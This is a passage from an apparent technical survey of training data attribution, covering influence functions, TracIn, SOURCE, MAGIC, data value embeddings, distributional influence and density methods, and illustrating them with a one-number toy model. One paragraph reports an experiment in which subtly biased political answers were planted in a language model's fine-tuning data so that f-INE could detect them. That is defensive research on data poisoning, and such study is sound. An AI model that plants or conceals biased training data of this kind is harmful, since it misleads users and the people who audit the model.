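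At ε = 0, the finished model minimizes this objective by construction, even if it is far from the minimum of its training loss. The derivation of the influence function is therefore valid again, with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix replacing the Hessian. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for this objective rather than an approximation to the usual influence.

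The one-number model shows the difference. After one pass through 10, 1, 2 and 3, it stood at 2.75, short of the minimum at 4. If we remove the 1 and keep training to convergence, the number rises to 5, a change of 2.25. But it would have risen to 4 with all the data, so 1.25 of that change comes only from training longer. The response function leaves out this part. For squared error, it treats all four data points as if they were 2.75. Taking away the 1 then gives (4 × 2.75 − 1)/3 = 3.33, a change of 0.58 without damping. The influence formula, evaluated at 2.75, predicts a change of 0.44.

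Bae and colleagues split the disagreement between retraining and the usual estimate into five parts:

- the warm-start gap, between training from the original starting weights and continuing from the finished ones;
- the proximity gap, which damping adds by holding the weights in place;
- the non-convergence gap, which comes from training for longer;
- the linearization error, from treating a curved response as a straight line;
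- the solver error, from inverting the curvature matrix only roughly.

Only the linearization and solver terms count as errors in this account, because the three gaps are differences between the questions being answered. Bae and colleagues measured all five terms for several small models by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time. In most of the neural networks, the gaps were much larger than the errors. In the one language model they tested, a two-layer Transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, the non-convergence gap was the largest of the five.

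They also compared the estimated changes in test loss with three kinds of measured change, using networks that classify handwritten digits. The table gives the linear correlations.

| Network | Training again from the start | Continuing from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
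| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty removals give only a rough correlation, but the contrast with the last column is too large to be due to chance. The rank correlations in that column were weaker in places, falling to 0.52 for LeNet. Grosse and colleagues adopted this account and checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response as the local target.

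Few people set out to ask this question, which limits the usefulness of the response. Bae and colleagues show that it is good enough for finding mislabeled examples, but an author cannot use it to learn what a model would be like if it had never seen her book. The response also depends on λ, which the researcher chooses, and it has a value even for a text the model never trained on, because the objective does not require *z* to have been in the training data.

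### Runs that drift apart

Schioppa and colleagues kept the original question of what happens when training uses slightly different data, and asked how long a prediction of the result can remain valid. They examined five assumptions behind influence methods and found ways around four of them.

1. *The loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped.* This would guarantee one best set of weights for each weighting of the data. Schioppa and colleagues prove that the formula doesn't need it. If the gradient is zero at some point and the Hessian there has an inverse, a slightly changed loss has a zero-gradient point nearby, and the usual formula locates it to first order.
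2. *The Hessian has a stable inverse.* When it doesn't, one can restrict the calculation to the directions with the largest curvatures, positive or negative, and hold the weights fixed in all others.
3. *The path of training doesn't matter.* A nearby zero-gradient point may exist without training ever arriving there. A sound prediction has to follow the steps of the run.
4. *The contributions of the steps add up.* TracIn follows the run but sums the contribution of each step separately, ignoring how a change at one step alters all the later ones. Schioppa and colleagues derive the missing term.
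5. *A small change in the data produces a proportionally small change in the weights.* All the methods they analyzed need this, and they found no general remedy when it fails.

The one-number model shows the term that TracIn leaves out. Each step multiplies any difference between two runs by 1 minus the learning rate times the curvature, which here is 1 − ¼ × 2 = ½. The 10 moved the number by 5 at the first step, and the next three steps cut that difference to 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625. If the curvature were −2, the factor would be 1.5, and ten steps would make the difference about 58 times as large.

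For a real network, Schioppa and colleagues bound the distance between the weights of the two runs after *T* steps:

‖θ(ε, *T*) − θ(0, *T*)‖ ≤ *C* ε *S* (1 + exp(2*AS*)).

Here *S* is the sum of the learning rates so far, *C* limits how strongly the reweighted examples can push the weights, and *A* limits how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the weights move. Because this is only an upper bound, Schioppa and colleagues tested how fast runs actually separate. They continued training two models, a BERT language model they had fine-tuned to classify sentiment and a ResNet image classifier, with and without extra weight on 16 examples. The distance between the runs grew exponentially with *S*, rapidly at first and then more slowly. In the slower phase, the fitted exponential rate for BERT was between 30 and 130. At BERT's learning rate of 0.00001, an exponential rate of 100 multiplies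 the distance by 2.7 every thousand steps.

Schioppa and colleagues then tested the predictions. From a saved checkpoint, they computed the influence of 32 training examples on 16 test examples. They then continued training from that checkpoint, lowering the weight of one training example by a hundredth in each run and keeping the batch order and all other randomness fixed. For BERT, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was high after a few steps, then dropped quickly and stayed near zero. For the ResNet, it never rose much above 0.3 and declined more slowly. They call this the fading of influence, and conclude that an influence score can predict the result of only a limited number of fine-tuning steps.

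The scores had some practical value when used that way. To correct a wrong prediction, Schioppa and colleagues relabeled the 50 training examples that most supported it and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this worked clearly better than relabeling random examples, but for the ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

The number of steps over which a prediction stays accurate must depend on the training recipe. The bound stops growing if the learning rate decays fast enough for *S* to level off, but the BERT run used a constant rate. The scores in the fading test also came from the checkpoint where the extra training began, so they could not account for the steps that followed. MAGIC accounts for those steps, and its high score on the fine-tuned GPT-2 models of Quirke and colleagues shows that a first-order prediction can stay accurate to the end of at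 least some runs.

### Fading and forgetting

Fading and forgetting can each happen without the other. Fading is a loss of accuracy in the prediction, while forgetting is a decline, during later training, in the effect that an example had just after the model saw it.

Suppose an example lowers the loss on three queries by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 nats per token, and an influence method predicts exactly this. After further training, the effects shrink to 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. The model has forgotten nine tenths of what the example contributed, but the correlation with the predictions is still 1 because correlation ignores overall size. If the effects instead become 0.2, −0.4 and 0.3, they are as large overall as before, but their correlation with the predictions is close to zero. The method's predictive power has then faded, even though the model has not forgotten the example.

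The correlations that Schioppa and colleagues measured therefore cannot show how much of an effect survives. To find that out, researchers would have to measure the effect's size directly at successive checkpoints. The runs moved further apart as training went on, but an example's specific contribution may disappear even as the two models become less alike, because differences in a large network can shrink along some directions of the weights while growing along others.

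### When the noise is larger than the effect

Averaging over many runs removes the variation between seeds, but slowly. Estimating an effect to within σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trained models, so halving the error takes four times as many.

Suppose the loss on a query varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats per token, and removing a certain page raises the loss by 0.001. To measure this with a standard error half the size of the effect, a researcher would have to train 3,200 models with the page and 3,200 without it.

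Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated that measuring the influence of every example in a dataset of 50,000 to within 0.1 would take millions of training runs. They avoided this by training each model on a random 70% of the data. Since each model is trained either with or without any given example, it helps estimate the influence of all of them, and the whole dataset needs only on the order of 1/σ² runs, where σ is the target error. This method measures a slightly different quantity, the average effect of adding an example to a random subset.

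A single training example can have a large effect on a model's output, but mostly for unusual queries. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet photographs and found 1,641 pairs in which a substantially memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect that large.

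Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise directly by retraining small image classifiers with and without each training example. For each pair of training and test images, they tested whether the leave-one-out effect differed significantly from zero. When the starting weights varied, the average p-value was 0.331 for handwritten digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A well-calibrated test would average 0.5 if no example had any effect. Varying only the batch order reduced these figures to 0.025 and 0.487. Pairs with a consistent effect were rare, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for those pairs.

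*LoRIF* (2026) combines averaging with matched seeds in a test on 1,024 short Wikipedia sequences. For each of 50 seeds, the test used one model trained on all the sequences and 50 models each trained without a different sequence, so measuring the effects of 50 examples took 2,550 training runs.

### Influence on a distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) treats the variation between seeds as part of what attribution should explain. A dataset and a training recipe determine a probability distribution over trained models, and each run draws one model from it. The distributional influence of an example is how the distribution of some measurement, such as the loss on a query, changes when that example is removed from the data.

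The result depends on how we measure the difference. Suppose that with a certain page in the data, every run gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.5. Without the page, half the runs give that answer 0.1 and the other half give it 0.9. The mean is still 0.5, so the page has no influence if we compare means. But removing the page raises the variance from 0 to 0.16. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.4. The page matters a good deal to a company that trains only one model, because without it that model would give the right answer a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9 instead of 0.5.

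Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case when fitting curves to a small synthetic dataset. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction at a test location more than removing any other, while removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose images whose removal would reduce the variance of a measurement while barely changing its mean, and retraining without those images had the predicted effect.

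They also derive the influence function without assuming convexity. Let *r* be the rate at which the current weights change as an example loses weight in the training loss. Each training step multiplies *r* by (1 − learning rate × curvature). If the example is in the batch, the step then adds the learning rate times the example's gradient. In the one-number model, with the number settled at 4 and the 10 in every batch, *r* goes from 0 to −3, −4.5 and −5.25, and approaches −6, the rate the influence function uses to predict a change of −1.5.

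Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a network whose training converges to a local minimum, apart from a component along flat directions. If the weights settle at a saddle point instead, they expect *r* to grow without limit. On a concrete-strength regression task, the correlation between the formula and full differentiation through the run reached about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions contributed almost nothing.

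On this account, a poor match with a single retrained model doesn't discredit an influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy", because a method can correctly predict how the distribution shifts and still miss the result of a single draw from it.

The proof replaces convexity with other strong assumptions. The learning rates must shrink but have an infinite sum, so training continues indefinitely. Gradient descent must converge quickly near the minima, and the example must not push the weights along flat directions. The proof also assumes that each example keeps returning in random batches, but in pretraining a model may see a text only once. If the 10 appeared in a single batch, *r* would jump to −3 and then halve at every step, approaching 0, while the formula would still give −6. The proof therefore offers little support for using influence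 functions on text that a model saw once, long before the end of training.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes a related method that avoids the Hessian. It samples many sets of model weights and calculates how the losses on the training example and the query vary together. If both losses tend to rise and fall together, giving the example more weight in training should lower the loss on the query. Flat directions don't cause division by zero, but the sampled weights have to represent the models that training could plausibly produce.

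### Influence as a test between two distributions

Comparing whole distributions doesn't by itself produce a ranking. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) imagine two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% but only in a tenth of runs, so the mean effect is the same. Someone who will retrain once should remove the first, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

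Panda and colleagues define the influence of training examples by how easily a statistical test can detect whether the training data included them. The test uses a measurement such as the loss on a query. It concludes that the examples were missing when they were present with probability α, and that they were present when they were missing with probability β. A stricter threshold for concluding that they were missing lowers α and raises β, and plotting one against the other gives a trade-off curve.

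If the measurements follow two bell curves with equal spread, the distance between their centers in standard deviations determines the whole curve:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. At μ = 1, a test with a false alarm rate of 5% misses 74% of removals. At μ = 3 it misses 9%. Panda and colleagues argue that because training consists of many similar steps, the curve for a whole run approaches this form. Examples can then be ranked by μ alone, with its sign giving the direction of the influence.

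Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of retrained models. The f-INE algorithm uses one main run and one auxiliary run. At each of many checkpoints, it measures how similar the query's gradient is to the average gradient of a batch that includes the examples, and to that of a batch without them. It subtracts the corresponding values computed on the auxiliary model to reduce trends common to both runs. This gives one set of similarities for batches with the examples and another for batches without them. The algorithm then tries a range of thresholds for telling the two sets apart, calculates μ for each threshold, and keeps the μ with the largest magnitude.

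Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B by adding instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to its fine-tuning data. More than 60% of the planted instructions were in the top fifth of the f-INE ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, which averages gradient similarities over checkpoints. One planted answer was a short story about Biden's childhood that ended on a doubtful note. Its LESS score was 0.04, because the mean similarities with and without it were nearly the same. Its f-INE score was 2.64, because one of the two distributions of similarities had a long tail that the other lacked.

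This result shows the benefit of considering more than the mean, but a shift in outcomes and a change in their spread can produce the same μ. The single-run algorithm also departs from the definition because it takes both sets of gradients from a model trained on all the data, including the suspect examples. Neither set shows how a model trained without those examples would behave.

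## Following influence through the training run

An influence function uses only the finished model, so it gives two copies of a text the same score even if one was in the first batch and the other in the last. Trajectory methods also use the training run, either through saved checkpoints or by replaying its steps. The simplest, TracIn, adds up how much the query's loss changed each time the model trained on an example. SOURCE, MAGIC and data value embeddings also account for how later training changed that contribution.

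### Adding up the steps

Every training step changes the loss on the query. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, credit that change to the example used at that step. The credits then sum exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

In the one-number run, the number starts at 0 and moves halfway towards 10, 1, 2 and 3 in turn, reaching 5, 3, 2.5 and 2.75. For a test value of 3, the squared error starts at 9 and becomes 4, 0, 0.25 and 0.06 after the four steps. Each example's credit is the amount by which its step reduces the error, so the 10 gets 5, the 1 gets 4, the 2 gets −0.25 and the 3 gets 0.19.

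Computing these credits directly requires knowing the query during training and gives no way to divide a batch's credit among its examples. TracIn therefore estimates each example's credit as the learning rate times the dot product of the example gradient and the query gradient, divided by the batch size. The estimate is accurate only for small steps. For the 10, it gives ¼ × 20 × 6 = 30 instead of 5, because the number jumps past the test value. Steps in real networks are much smaller. On a digit classifier with 240,000 weights, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between estimated and actual changes in loss at each step.

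Developers rarely save the weights at every step, so the practical version, TracInCP, uses checkpoints:

score(*z*, *q*) = Σᵢ η(*i*) ∇L(*z*, θᵢ)ᵀ ∇L(*q*, θᵢ),

where θᵢ are the weights at checkpoint *i*. The formula assumes that the model trains on every example once between each checkpoint and the next. That is reasonable for a small dataset that the model goes through many times, but not for pretraining, where it may see a text only once. The formula also gives a score to texts that were never in the training data.

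TracInCP ignores the order of the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that it gives two identical examples the same score, whereas their exact credits would almost certainly differ. Garima and colleagues consider ignoring order an improvement in one sense, because another run would use a different order. That makes sense for questions about a training recipe, but less so for questions about one released model. Even the version that uses every step leaves out part of the effect of order, because an example's credit for a step stays the same regardless of how many steps follow.

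Garima and colleagues also argue that removing an example is the wrong test of its influence when the data contain near-copies of it. To test TracInCP, they mislabeled a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. The ranking is useful for cleaning data, but this experiment doesn't show that the scores predict the result of retraining.

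### What later steps do to an earlier change

To predict the effect of skipping an example at one step, we have to follow the resulting change in the weights to the end of the run. Suppose two runs are identical except that the second skips example *z* at step *s*. With one example per batch, their weights differ immediately after that step by δ(*s*) = η(*s*) ∇L(*z*, θ(*s* − 1)).

At the next step, both runs train on the same data but from slightly different weights, so their gradients differ by about H δ, where H is the Hessian for that step's batch. The gradient step subtracts η times this difference, which leaves

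δ(*t*) ≈ (I − η(*t*) H(*t*)) δ(*t* − 1).

Every remaining step multiplies the difference again. The predicted rise in the query's loss from skipping *z* is therefore

∇L(*q*, θ(*T*))ᵀ (I − η(*T*)H(*T*)) … (I − η(*s* + 1)H(*s* + 1)) η(*s*) ∇L(*z*, θ(*s* − 1)).

TracIn leaves out the product in the middle, which is the additivity problem that Schioppa and colleagues identified. It also uses the query gradient at the time of each step instead of at the end of training. The table compares each step's exact credit in the one-number run with the effect of skipping that step and with the formula's prediction.

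| Example | Drop in the query's loss at its step | Rise in the final loss if skipped | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The 1 has a large credit, but skipping it leaves the final loss unchanged, because the number ends at 3.25 instead of 2.75 and both are equally far from 3. The formula predicts this shift in the number exactly. Its error in the last column comes from treating the query's loss as a straight line.

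How much of a change to a network's weights survives further training depends on the curvature of the loss in the direction of the change. After a thousand steps with a learning rate of 0.001, 99% of the change remains if the curvature is 0.01, 37% if it is 1, and 0.004% if it is 10.

### Two learning-rate schedules

The learning rate matters as much as the curvature. We can isolate its effect in the one-number model by using half the squared error as the loss, which makes the curvature 1. Each example then moves the number towards the example's value by a fraction of the distance equal to the learning rate. The example's initial weight in the number is that same fraction, and each later step multiplies the weight by 1 minus that step's learning rate.

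With a constant learning rate of 0.1, every example enters with a weight of 0.1. An example followed by 50 others keeps 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of that weight and ends with about 0.0005. The last example still has its full 0.1, nearly 200 times as much.

If the learning rate at step *t* is instead 1/*t*, the example at that step enters with a weight of 1/*t*. Later steps multiply this weight by *t*/(*t* + 1), (*t* + 1)/(*t* + 2) and so on up to (*T* − 1)/*T*. The intermediate terms cancel, so the example keeps a fraction *t*/*T* of that weight and ends with 1/*T*. Every other example also ends with a weight of 1/*T*, so the fitted number is the mean of the data. In a run of 100 steps, the two schedules compare as follows.

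| Step of the example | Constant rate: share kept | Constant rate: final weight | Rate 1/*t*: share kept | Rate 1/*t*: final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008% | 0.000008 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.0005 | 50% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.1 | 100% | 0.01 |

The learning-rate schedule therefore determines whether early data look forgotten at the end. Under the 1/*t* schedule, the tenth example retains only 10% of its peak effect, yet it influences the final number as much as the last example does. Low retention doesn't necessarily mean that an example has less influence than later ones. Real pretraining schedules match neither of these schedules, and a network has many curvatures at once, so retention in language models has to be measured in real runs.

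### SOURCE

Applying the propagation formula exactly requires the weights from every step. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) knew of no one who had done this for a model with more than 300,000 weights. Their method, SOURCE, uses a few checkpoints instead, and estimates how removing an example would change the final model on average over different batch orders.

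SOURCE divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. In a segment of *K* steps with learning rate η, a change made earlier keeps a fraction exp(−η*K*σ) of its size in a direction with curvature σ. For examples used within the segment, SOURCE multiplies the gradient by

(1 − exp(−η*K*σ)) / σ,

where an undamped influence function would multiply it by 1/σ.

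With 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.1, the influence function and SOURCE both multiply the gradient by about 1 where the curvature is 1. Where the curvature is 0.01, the influence function multiplies the gradient by 100, as if training had continued until the weights settled. SOURCE multiplies it by only 9.5 because the run ends before then. Adding damping of 1/(η*K*), here 0.1, to the influence function gives a similar value of 9.1. This gives researchers a reason to choose a particular damping constant, which they otherwise have to tune by hand.

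The segments can also correspond to stages of training. To estimate how pretraining text influences a fine-tuned model, SOURCE computes the text's effect at the end of the first segment, then shrinks that effect according to the second segment's curvature and learning rate. An ordinary influence function cannot separate the two stages.

For each checkpoint it uses, SOURCE takes about as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints for most of their tests, on models of up to 120 million weights. When they retrained models on random halves of the data, SOURCE predicted the results better than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC on every task when scores came from a single training run, and on every task except CIFAR-10 when scores were averaged over ten runs. Its advantage was greatest for models that had trained briefly or on two datasets in sequence. All the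 methods were much less accurate at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

Because SOURCE averages over a segment, it doesn't distinguish an example seen at the start of a segment from one seen at the end. It also assumes that gradients and curvatures at different steps are independent, although consecutive steps start from nearly the same weights.

### MAGIC

For a single training run, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to each training example's weight. This derivative measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in that weight during the run, with the model's starting weights, data order and all other randomness held fixed. The method can reproduce the calculations of the optimizer that trained the model, including Adam.

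MAGIC works backwards from the query, using an algorithm called REPLAY:

1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final weights.
2. Load the weights, optimizer state and batch from the last step, and compute how each example in the batch affected the query through that step.
3. Convert the query gradient into a gradient with respect to the weights and optimizer state before that step.
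4. Repeat for the previous step, back to the start, and add up each example's effects.

Storing the model at every step would take too much space, so REPLAY rebuilds a missing state by rerunning the updates from the nearest earlier checkpoint. *GUILD* (2026) describes this procedure and uses MAGIC to attribute the behavior of policies trained on recorded demonstrations. For a run of *T* steps, REPLAY takes on the order of *T* log *T* training steps but only log *T* stored states.

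Ilyas and Engstrom retrained models after removing a random 1% of the training data. The rank correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss well. Its accuracy declined as they removed more data, up to 20%, because a straight-line prediction gets worse as the dataset differs more from the original.

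Each query requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. This took 15 minutes on one processor for the CIFAR-10 model, but for a month-long pretraining run, each query would take three to five months on the hardware used for pretraining.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed when there are many queries. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can start from a weighted sum of query gradients and return the same weighted sum of their influence scores. Queries that depend on similar training data can then share a pass. The paper introduces two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to recover the scores themselves, and SPELL is designed to rank the effects of removing training data correctly for every query. With the same number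 of passes, each outperformed the available alternatives at its own task, both on an image classifier and on a 92-million-weight language model trained on short stories. Both methods still needed one forward pass of differentiation through the training run for every backward pass.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the weight of an example must change the derivative only slightly. Many standard training routines don't meet this condition. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) modifies routines to meet it, for models of up to 2 billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it is often enough to use the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point. This leaves out the data from those first steps, a serious omission for anyone who wants to know whether the earliest data still matter.

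### Data value embeddings

Most of the computation in the propagation formula can also be done without the query. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the final loss on a query if training skips one example at one step and uses the same batches for the rest of the run. The method computes everything in the formula except the query gradient and stores the result as the example's data value embedding. Scoring a new query then takes one gradient and a dot product with each embedding.

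The embeddings come from a backward pass over gradients saved during training. Wang and colleagues approximate each step's Hessian by a sum of products of the gradients with themselves. If *g* is the gradient of an example used at step *s*, its embedding is

*e* = η(*s*) [*g* − Σ (*g*′ᵀ*g*) *e*′],

where the sum runs over all examples in later steps, with gradients *g*′ and embeddings *e*′. Later examples with similar gradients therefore reduce an example's influence, while unrelated ones leave it alone. Suppose that there is one weight, every gradient is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The last example's embedding is 0.1, the one before it is 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09, and the one before that is 0.1 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.09) = 0.081. This is the same decline as under the constant schedule above.

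Wang and colleagues compress the gradients with random projections to save space. For Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, trained on 1% of a text collection called the Pile, the embeddings took up 171 gigabytes. The method processed 668 examples per second on one processor, compared with 42 for LoGRA, a fast implementation of influence functions. On a small digit classifier, the method's scores correlated strongly with the results of skipping examples, while scores from influence functions correlated very weakly.

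In the Pythia-410M run, the method gave high scores to data from a very brief period at the start and low scores to data from the long period that followed. Scores then rose gradually towards the end of the run. According to Wang and colleagues, the earliest data scored high because gradients were large at the start of training, and the data that followed scored low because many later examples taught the model similar things.

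In a second experiment, they trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for three passes over the data and used a copy of one training text, about a military video game, as the query. After the first pass, the most influential example was a different text, about the history of war. The copied text ranked first after the second and third passes.

They also tested whether timing matters in practice by selecting better batches during only part of a Pythia-410M run. Selecting in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting throughout. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the benefit. This supports the idea that early and late data matter most, although the experiment measured the benefit of choosing better batches rather than the effect of removing particular texts.

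The shape of the curve also depends on scaling, because Wang and colleagues divided each batch's score by its learning rate. Under the 1/*t* schedule, every batch has the same final weight, 1/*T*. Dividing that by the learning rate gives *t*/*T*, which rises steadily towards the end of training. A rise in the scaled scores therefore doesn't by itself show that late data have more influence on the finished model.

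### How accurate the propagated estimates are

Data value embeddings use the formula for plain gradient descent, but developers train most language models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, so skipping an example also changes the averages that determine later steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues extended the formula to include these averages. They then skipped individual examples in real AdamW runs and compared the results with both formulas' predictions. The table gives rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they reported for three of their four settings.

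| Model and training data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

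Using the right optimizer helped in every case, but the predictions remained poor at high learning rates. Most of the remaining error came from assuming that the weights respond linearly. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over the remaining steps. Differences in rounding and hardware accounted for little of the error. On the digit models, the AdamW formula ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly for batches near the end of training and progressively less well for earlier batches.

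These results weaken the evidence for the pattern in Pythia-410M, because Wang and colleagues used the plain formula as a stand-in for Adam, and errors should be largest for the earliest data. They don't contradict MAGIC's much higher correlations, because Deng and colleagues didn't test MAGIC, and predicting the effect of skipping one example at one step is a different test from predicting the effect of removing 1% of the data.

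The errors also matter when developers use attribution to choose data during training. Deng and colleagues selected examples by their predicted effect several steps ahead. Predicting further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. For a digit classifier, the best horizon they tried was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

### Influence that changes sign

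A single score for the whole run can hide the fact that an example helps at one stage and hurts at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to predict the features of animals and plants. It learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then one mammal from another. The "dog" example at first helped the network predict the features of a sparrow, since both are animals, but hurt those predictions when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds.

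Retraining without the dog showed a similar pattern over time. Lee and colleagues also removed examples for only short periods, and found the largest effect when they did so at the stage where the estimated influence peaked.

Their explanation treats training as a gradual shift of probability between two kinds of solution, such as a network that separates mammals from birds and one that doesn't. They measure influence with Bayesian influence functions, which measure how the losses on two examples vary together. If *p* is the probability of the new solution, the shift adds *p*(1 − *p*) times the product of the two examples' average changes in loss. If the new solution lowers the losses by 2 and 1, this term is 0.18 at *p* = 0.1, peaks at 0.5 when *p* = 0.5, and falls to 0.18 at *p* = 0.9. Influence should therefore peak during a transition, especially between examples whose losses change most.

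Lee and colleagues measured how tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text influence each other in Pythia language models. This influence began to grow after about 128 training steps, peaked at around 30,000 and then declined, which matches when other researchers had seen the corresponding circuit develop. The influence between opening and closing marks, such as brackets, changed sign early in training. In a separate experiment with a small language model, giving repeated patterns more weight sped up the circuit's development more when done just as the circuit began to form than when done earlier.

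Lee and colleagues point out that positive and negative contributions could cancel in methods that sum influence over the training run. The total may still be right if the question is only about the finished model. Their theory describes idealized Bayesian learning, and they regard its connection to ordinary gradient descent as the main gap.

### Literature early, STEM later

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid choosing a query by measuring how far each update moves the model towards its final weights. If an update Δ changes the weights from θ to θ + Δ and the run ends at θ*, the contribution is the drop in squared distance:

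‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − θ − Δ‖² = 2Δᵀ(θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖².

The one-number run ended at 2.75. In that run, the 10 contributes 2.5 and the 1 contributes 5, because the 10 moved the number too far and the 1 moved it back.

Nishida and colleagues applied the measure to 18 training runs from the Pythia and PolyPythia collections. The models had 70 million to 12 billion weights, and each run had 154 checkpoints. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, usually no more than 1% of examples moved the model away from its final weights, but near the end 8–10% did.

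The kind of text that contributed most also changed. Nishida and colleagues sampled equal numbers of texts from 26 subject areas and examined those with the top and bottom 5% of contributions. In the first half of training, science and computing texts made up a large share of the bottom group, while literature ranked relatively higher. Later, science and computing became more common in the top group and literature in the bottom group. This crossover was broadly consistent across model sizes, starting weights and data orders, apart from one run that other researchers had already identified as abnormal.

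The evidence is weaker for the early part of the pattern. When Nishida and colleagues replayed parts of a run with the 70-million-weight model, the rank correlation between their checkpoint estimates and the exact contributions was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. They also assumed plain gradient descent when dividing an update among its examples, although the models were trained with Adam.

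An example with a large contribution may not have a lasting effect on what the model can do. Moving closer to the final weights may change the model's predictions a lot or hardly at all, and later training might have made the same move without the example. This may be why the middle of training looks important here, whereas Wang and colleagues gave low scores to much of it. When Nishida and colleagues instead used TracIn-style scores for the loss on texts from particular subjects, the results depended on the subject and didn't consistently show the shift from literature to science.

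## Training data density and the work of Kirchenbauer and colleagues

Training data density is the amount of training text close to a query in meaning. It depends only on the text, unlike influence functions and trajectory methods, which use a model's gradients. If a model does better on queries with more training text around them, density explains part of its behavior without attributing it to any single document. In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) tested this idea first by planting test questions in fine-tuning data, and then by measuring density across an entire pretraining corpus.

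### The data attribution hypothesis

Kirchenbauer and colleagues define the "data attribution hypothesis" as the belief that specific behaviors of a model trace back to a specific set of training examples. They point out that attribution researchers usually also implicitly assume that this set is small compared with the corpus. A list of the ten most influential documents is useful only if those ten account for much of the behavior.

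Kirchenbauer and colleagues do not assume that only a few training documents matter for a query. The relevant text may be ten thousand pages that each contribute a little. They also study the corpus itself instead of the trained model's gradients, and ask whether the amount of training text similar to a test question predicts how well the model answers it.

Density estimates suit cases where many documents contain the same fact. If five hundred encyclopedia pages give the moon's diameter, removing any one page changes nothing, but a density estimate includes all of them.

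### Kernel density estimation

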